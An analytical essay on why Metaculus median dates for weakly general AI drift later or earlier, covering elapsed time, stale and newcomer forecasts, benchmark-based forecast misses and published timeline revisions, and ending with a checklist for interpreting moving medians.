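The median date for an AI milestone can get later for a year even if forecasters haven't become more sceptical about AI. The best-known example comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which a user named Anthony (2020) posted in January 2020 and about 1,800 people have answered. A companion question covers a more demanding milestone, the "first general AI system". Both are still open.

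The table shows the medians that Metaculus displayed on various dates. A quarter of the crowd's probability lies before the range in the third column and a quarter after it.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | Middle half of the probability | First general AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Dec 2025 to May 2030 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
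| November 2025 | November 2027 | – | – |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Sept 2026 to Nov 2029 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later. It then moved almost a year earlier in three months. The size of the change depends heavily on the starting point. An undated Metaculus reading, probably from early 2025 because only 1,523 people had answered by then, has a median of 21 October 2027, and the median in October 2026 was almost the same. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* records an earlier median of January 2026, which has now passed and was about 25 years earlier than the crowd had forecast in early 2020.

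### News, stale forecasts and newcomers

News can move the median, but so can changes in who has forecast recently. On 18 July 2025, Metaculus counted 1,663 forecasters on the question, so at least several dozen people, and perhaps more than 150, joined over the next 15 months. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 57 or so out of 1,800 hold half the total. Newcomers could therefore have caused much of the movement even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind.

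Automatic withdrawal after 10 percent of a question's lifetime removes few old forecasts here, because this question runs from 2020 to 2200 and a forecast could count for 18 years.

When a survey asks the same people each time, new respondents can't be the reason the result changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small changes in the averages hid larger individual changes in both directions. While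 74 percent of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent went up by more than that and 11 percent went down by more, although some of these larger changes may have come from careless answers.

### Eleven months without the event

A median date also moves later as time passes. If a forecaster believes that a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year, her median is always the same distance away, so after eleven months without the milestone, her median date is eleven months later. The Metaculus median moved 16 months later in the eleven months to July 2026, so time alone would account for about two thirds of the delay.

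The remaining five months reflect a modest change in outlook. A median 20 months away implies a 34 percent chance per year, and one 25 months away implies 28 percent. By late October 2026 the median was about ten months away, which implies 56 percent.

It may seem odd that a rational forecaster can expect her median date to get later, given that she can't expect her forecasts to rise or fall on average. The explanation is that we only see this drift if the question stays open. The median in July 2025 was 21.5 months away. With a constant chance, that implies an average wait of 31 months and a 30 percent chance of the event in the first eleven months. If it happens in that time, it does so after about 5 months on average. If it doesn't, the average wait, counted from the start, rises to 42 months. Together these give

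0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 42 ≈ 31

Her expected date therefore doesn't drift once we include the cases in which the event happens.

A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance of an event should move her predicted date later by more than the time that has passed without it. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent. After a year without the event, 10 percent is more likely, and her estimate of the chance in the following year falls from 30 to 24 percent.

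The crowd's own distribution shows how much this can matter. If F is the probability that the crowd gave to the event happening by a certain date, and the event has not happened by today, the new median is the date at which

F(new median) = [1 + F(today)] / 2

In July 2025 the crowd gave the event roughly a one-in-three chance of happening by June 2026. When it had not happened by then, the new median should have been the date at which the old distribution reached two thirds. If we spread the probability evenly between the published quartiles, that date is in the first half of 2029. The median that Metaculus displayed in June 2026 was about a year earlier. Either other news led forecasters to expect the event sooner, or many of them never returned to update their forecasts after months had passed without it.

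The October 2026 reading suggests that some didn't. A quarter of the crowd's probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought an existing system would turn out to qualify. If nobody believed this and we remove that probability, the same formula gives a median of about October 2028, more than a year later than the published one.

A related Metaculus question avoids the drift because it asks for a duration, the number of months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median was 42.2 months in the undated reading, 32.8 in October 2025 and 28.1 a year later. Fewer than 400 people had answered, but their forecasts don't suggest that the crowd was losing confidence in fast progress while the date for weakly general AI got later. Forecasts for the first general AI system don't suggest this either. Their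 median moved four months earlier between October 2025 and June 2026, even though almost eight months had passed.

### What an unresolved question can show

We can't run the error-on-revision regression on an open question because it has no outcome yet, but we can still test whether one revision predicts the next. For a date question, we first have to subtract the drift. In the next table, we subtract it for the weakly general AI question, assuming a constant yearly chance that the event happens. Positive numbers mean later dates.

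| Period | Months passed | Change in median, months | Change after subtracting drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2025 | 3.4 | +5.5 | +2.1 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 7.7 | +8.2 | +0.5 |
| June to October 2026 | 4.2 | −9.7 | −13.9 |

Before the adjustment, the first two changes look like a slow crowd moving steadily towards later dates. After the adjustment, the first change is small, the second is almost zero, and the third is large and in the opposite direction. In any case, three revisions are far too few to estimate a slope.

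Even a long run of revisions in one direction would not prove underreaction. Several pieces of disappointing news can come in a row by chance. Stale forecasts can also produce such a run, even if everyone who updates does so correctly.

The probability that the event happens before a fixed date is easier to interpret than the median. If we again spread the probability evenly between the quartiles, the crowd's probability of weakly general AI before 2028 was about 56 percent in July 2025, 43 percent in June 2026 and 54 percent in October 2026. The median's long slide and sudden reversal therefore correspond to a fall of about 13 points and a rise of about 11. But this probability should also fall while nothing happens, and it jumps to 100 percent if the event occurs. A test that uses only open questions leaves out those jumps, so it will find a downward trend even in rational forecasts.

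### Which survey results carry over to AI?

The survey results give no clear reason to expect median forecasts on AI questions to lag. In the economic surveys, averages lagged mainly because forecasters had different private signals. AI companies announce new models publicly, and benchmark scores are available to everyone, so a lag would have to come mainly from differences in how forecasters interpret the same information.

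Some important evidence isn't public. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a report on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data because it considered them proprietary.

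Secret information of this kind does not produce the lag found in the surveys, because it isn't spread across the forecasters. If only a few company insiders have it, and they don't forecast on the platform, the crowd lacks that information but may still react correctly to what it knows.

Forecasts of company earnings are more prone to overreaction at long horizons. This is more relevant to the question about the first general AI system, whose median is four years away, than to the one about weakly general AI, whose median is less than a year away. Slow feedback may also encourage overreaction. The weakly general AI question has been open for more than six years and nobody has received a final score on it, so forecasters can't learn from it whether they usually change their forecasts too much.

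### Short-term AI forecasts that can be checked

Questions about benchmarks and revenue resolve sooner, and most recent forecasts on them were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own forecasts and those of others on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with what happened. The benchmarks in the table are FrontierMath (difficult maths problems), LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), and METR's 80 percent time horizon (the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time).

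| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

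Todd's forecasts for the first two benchmarks were more optimistic than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concludes from benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The time horizon forecasts show the error most clearly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The expert panel forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling time of about seven months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had just estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which would give 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the same date. The panel therefore expected progress to slow down. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a new model had almost reached the panel's forecast for December.

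These misses don't by themselves prove slow updating. A panelist who has forecast only once hasn't revised, so her miss may come from starting with the wrong view of the trend. Suppose a panel's forecasts are always 20 points too low, whether it has just revised up or down. Its revisions don't predict its errors, so the panel is too pessimistic but doesn't underreact.

The misses also aren't independent. If each of five outcomes had an even chance of exceeding the median forecast, independently of the others, all five would exceed it only 3 percent of the time. If one unexpected acceleration in AI progress determined all five, they would all exceed it half the time. The five misses in the table may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

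In explaining his errors, Todd describes both a wrong starting view and a delay in correcting it. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise in a score from 2 to 4 percent as similar to one from 10 to 12 percent, although on an exponential trend it is a doubling, equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

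Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. He and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now.

Longer track records are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions, not all about AI, that had resolved by mid-2025. Metaculus reviewed 88 resolved AI questions about dates and quantities and found that its Community Prediction had an average error score of 0.096, where lower is better, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The crowd's forecasts were therefore clearly informative, although they were overconfident on its worst questions. These scores don't show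 how well the crowd updated.

A reader also can't simply move a long-term date in proportion to a short-term miss. In the survey where forecasters underestimated the time horizon, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute set a high bar by defining AGI as an AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be roughly in the late 2050s.

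Benchmark scores can also improve faster than AI's ability to do ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had extrapolated. If he is right, a forecaster could have greatly underestimated benchmark results and still have given a reasonable date for AGI.

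### Forecasters who explain their revisions

Named forecasters often publish the reasons for a revision, so readers can check whether the evidence was new. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

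Two of his changes show how a forecast date can move a long way without the forecaster overreacting. He cut the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years of human work to one. Starting from a horizon of 1.5 hours and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, reaching three years requires 12 doublings, which take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Reaching one year takes only 42 months at the new rate. The forecasters' own model is more complicated, but in this simple version the two changes together move the date two years earlier.

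Most of the reasons were new, including results for recent models and a revised version of METR's benchmark. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also changed the doubling time after further analysis of existing data, so they were partly responding late to evidence they already had.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. The METR report in November caused a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human AI researchers, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

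All three revisions in 2026 moved the median to an earlier date. The passing of time pushes dates later, so these revisions are better evidence of underreaction than a run of later dates would be. They are still weak evidence, because a single surprising report caused most of the movement. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction, but thinks many people should have updated months earlier on what the companies were saying about themselves, and worries that some are now going too far.

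The Metaculus median was already 3 September 2027 ten days before the METR report, so the report can't explain why the crowd had moved towards earlier dates. If the median moves even earlier in later months, that wouldn't necessarily mean the crowd is slowly absorbing October's news, because it may also be responding to November's.

### A procedure for readers

When a median on an AI question moves, a reader can check several things before deciding whether it has moved too little or too much:

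1. Check that the question, its conditions and its definition are the same in both readings. Then subtract the time that has passed from any change in a median date, or compare the probability of the event before a fixed date.
2. Find out how many people have updated since the news. The total number of forecasters doesn't show this. If the platform doesn't publish the number of recent updates, new comments are a rough guide to attention. The weakly general AI question gained 52 comments between October 2025 and June 2026, and 65 in the four months after that.
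3. Compare recent forecasts with older ones, preferably from the same people. If people who returned after the news moved a long way and most others haven't returned, the median may have further to go. If the recent forecasts come mainly from newcomers, the crowd may only have changed its membership.
4. See whether much of the probability is on dates that have already passed. If so, find out whether forecasters think the event may already have happened or just haven't updated.
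5. Look for the reasons behind the movement and check when the evidence became available. A response to old evidence suggests that people were slow, while a response to new evidence doesn't.

Readers shouldn't correct the median by multiplying its latest revision by a coefficient from inflation forecasts. By July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI had moved 16 months later. Applying Coibion and Gorodnichenko's coefficient of about 1.2 to that delay would have given a prediction of spring 2030, just before the median moved to a date almost a year earlier. Applying it to that second move would have put the arrival in the summer of 2026, months before the forecast was made.
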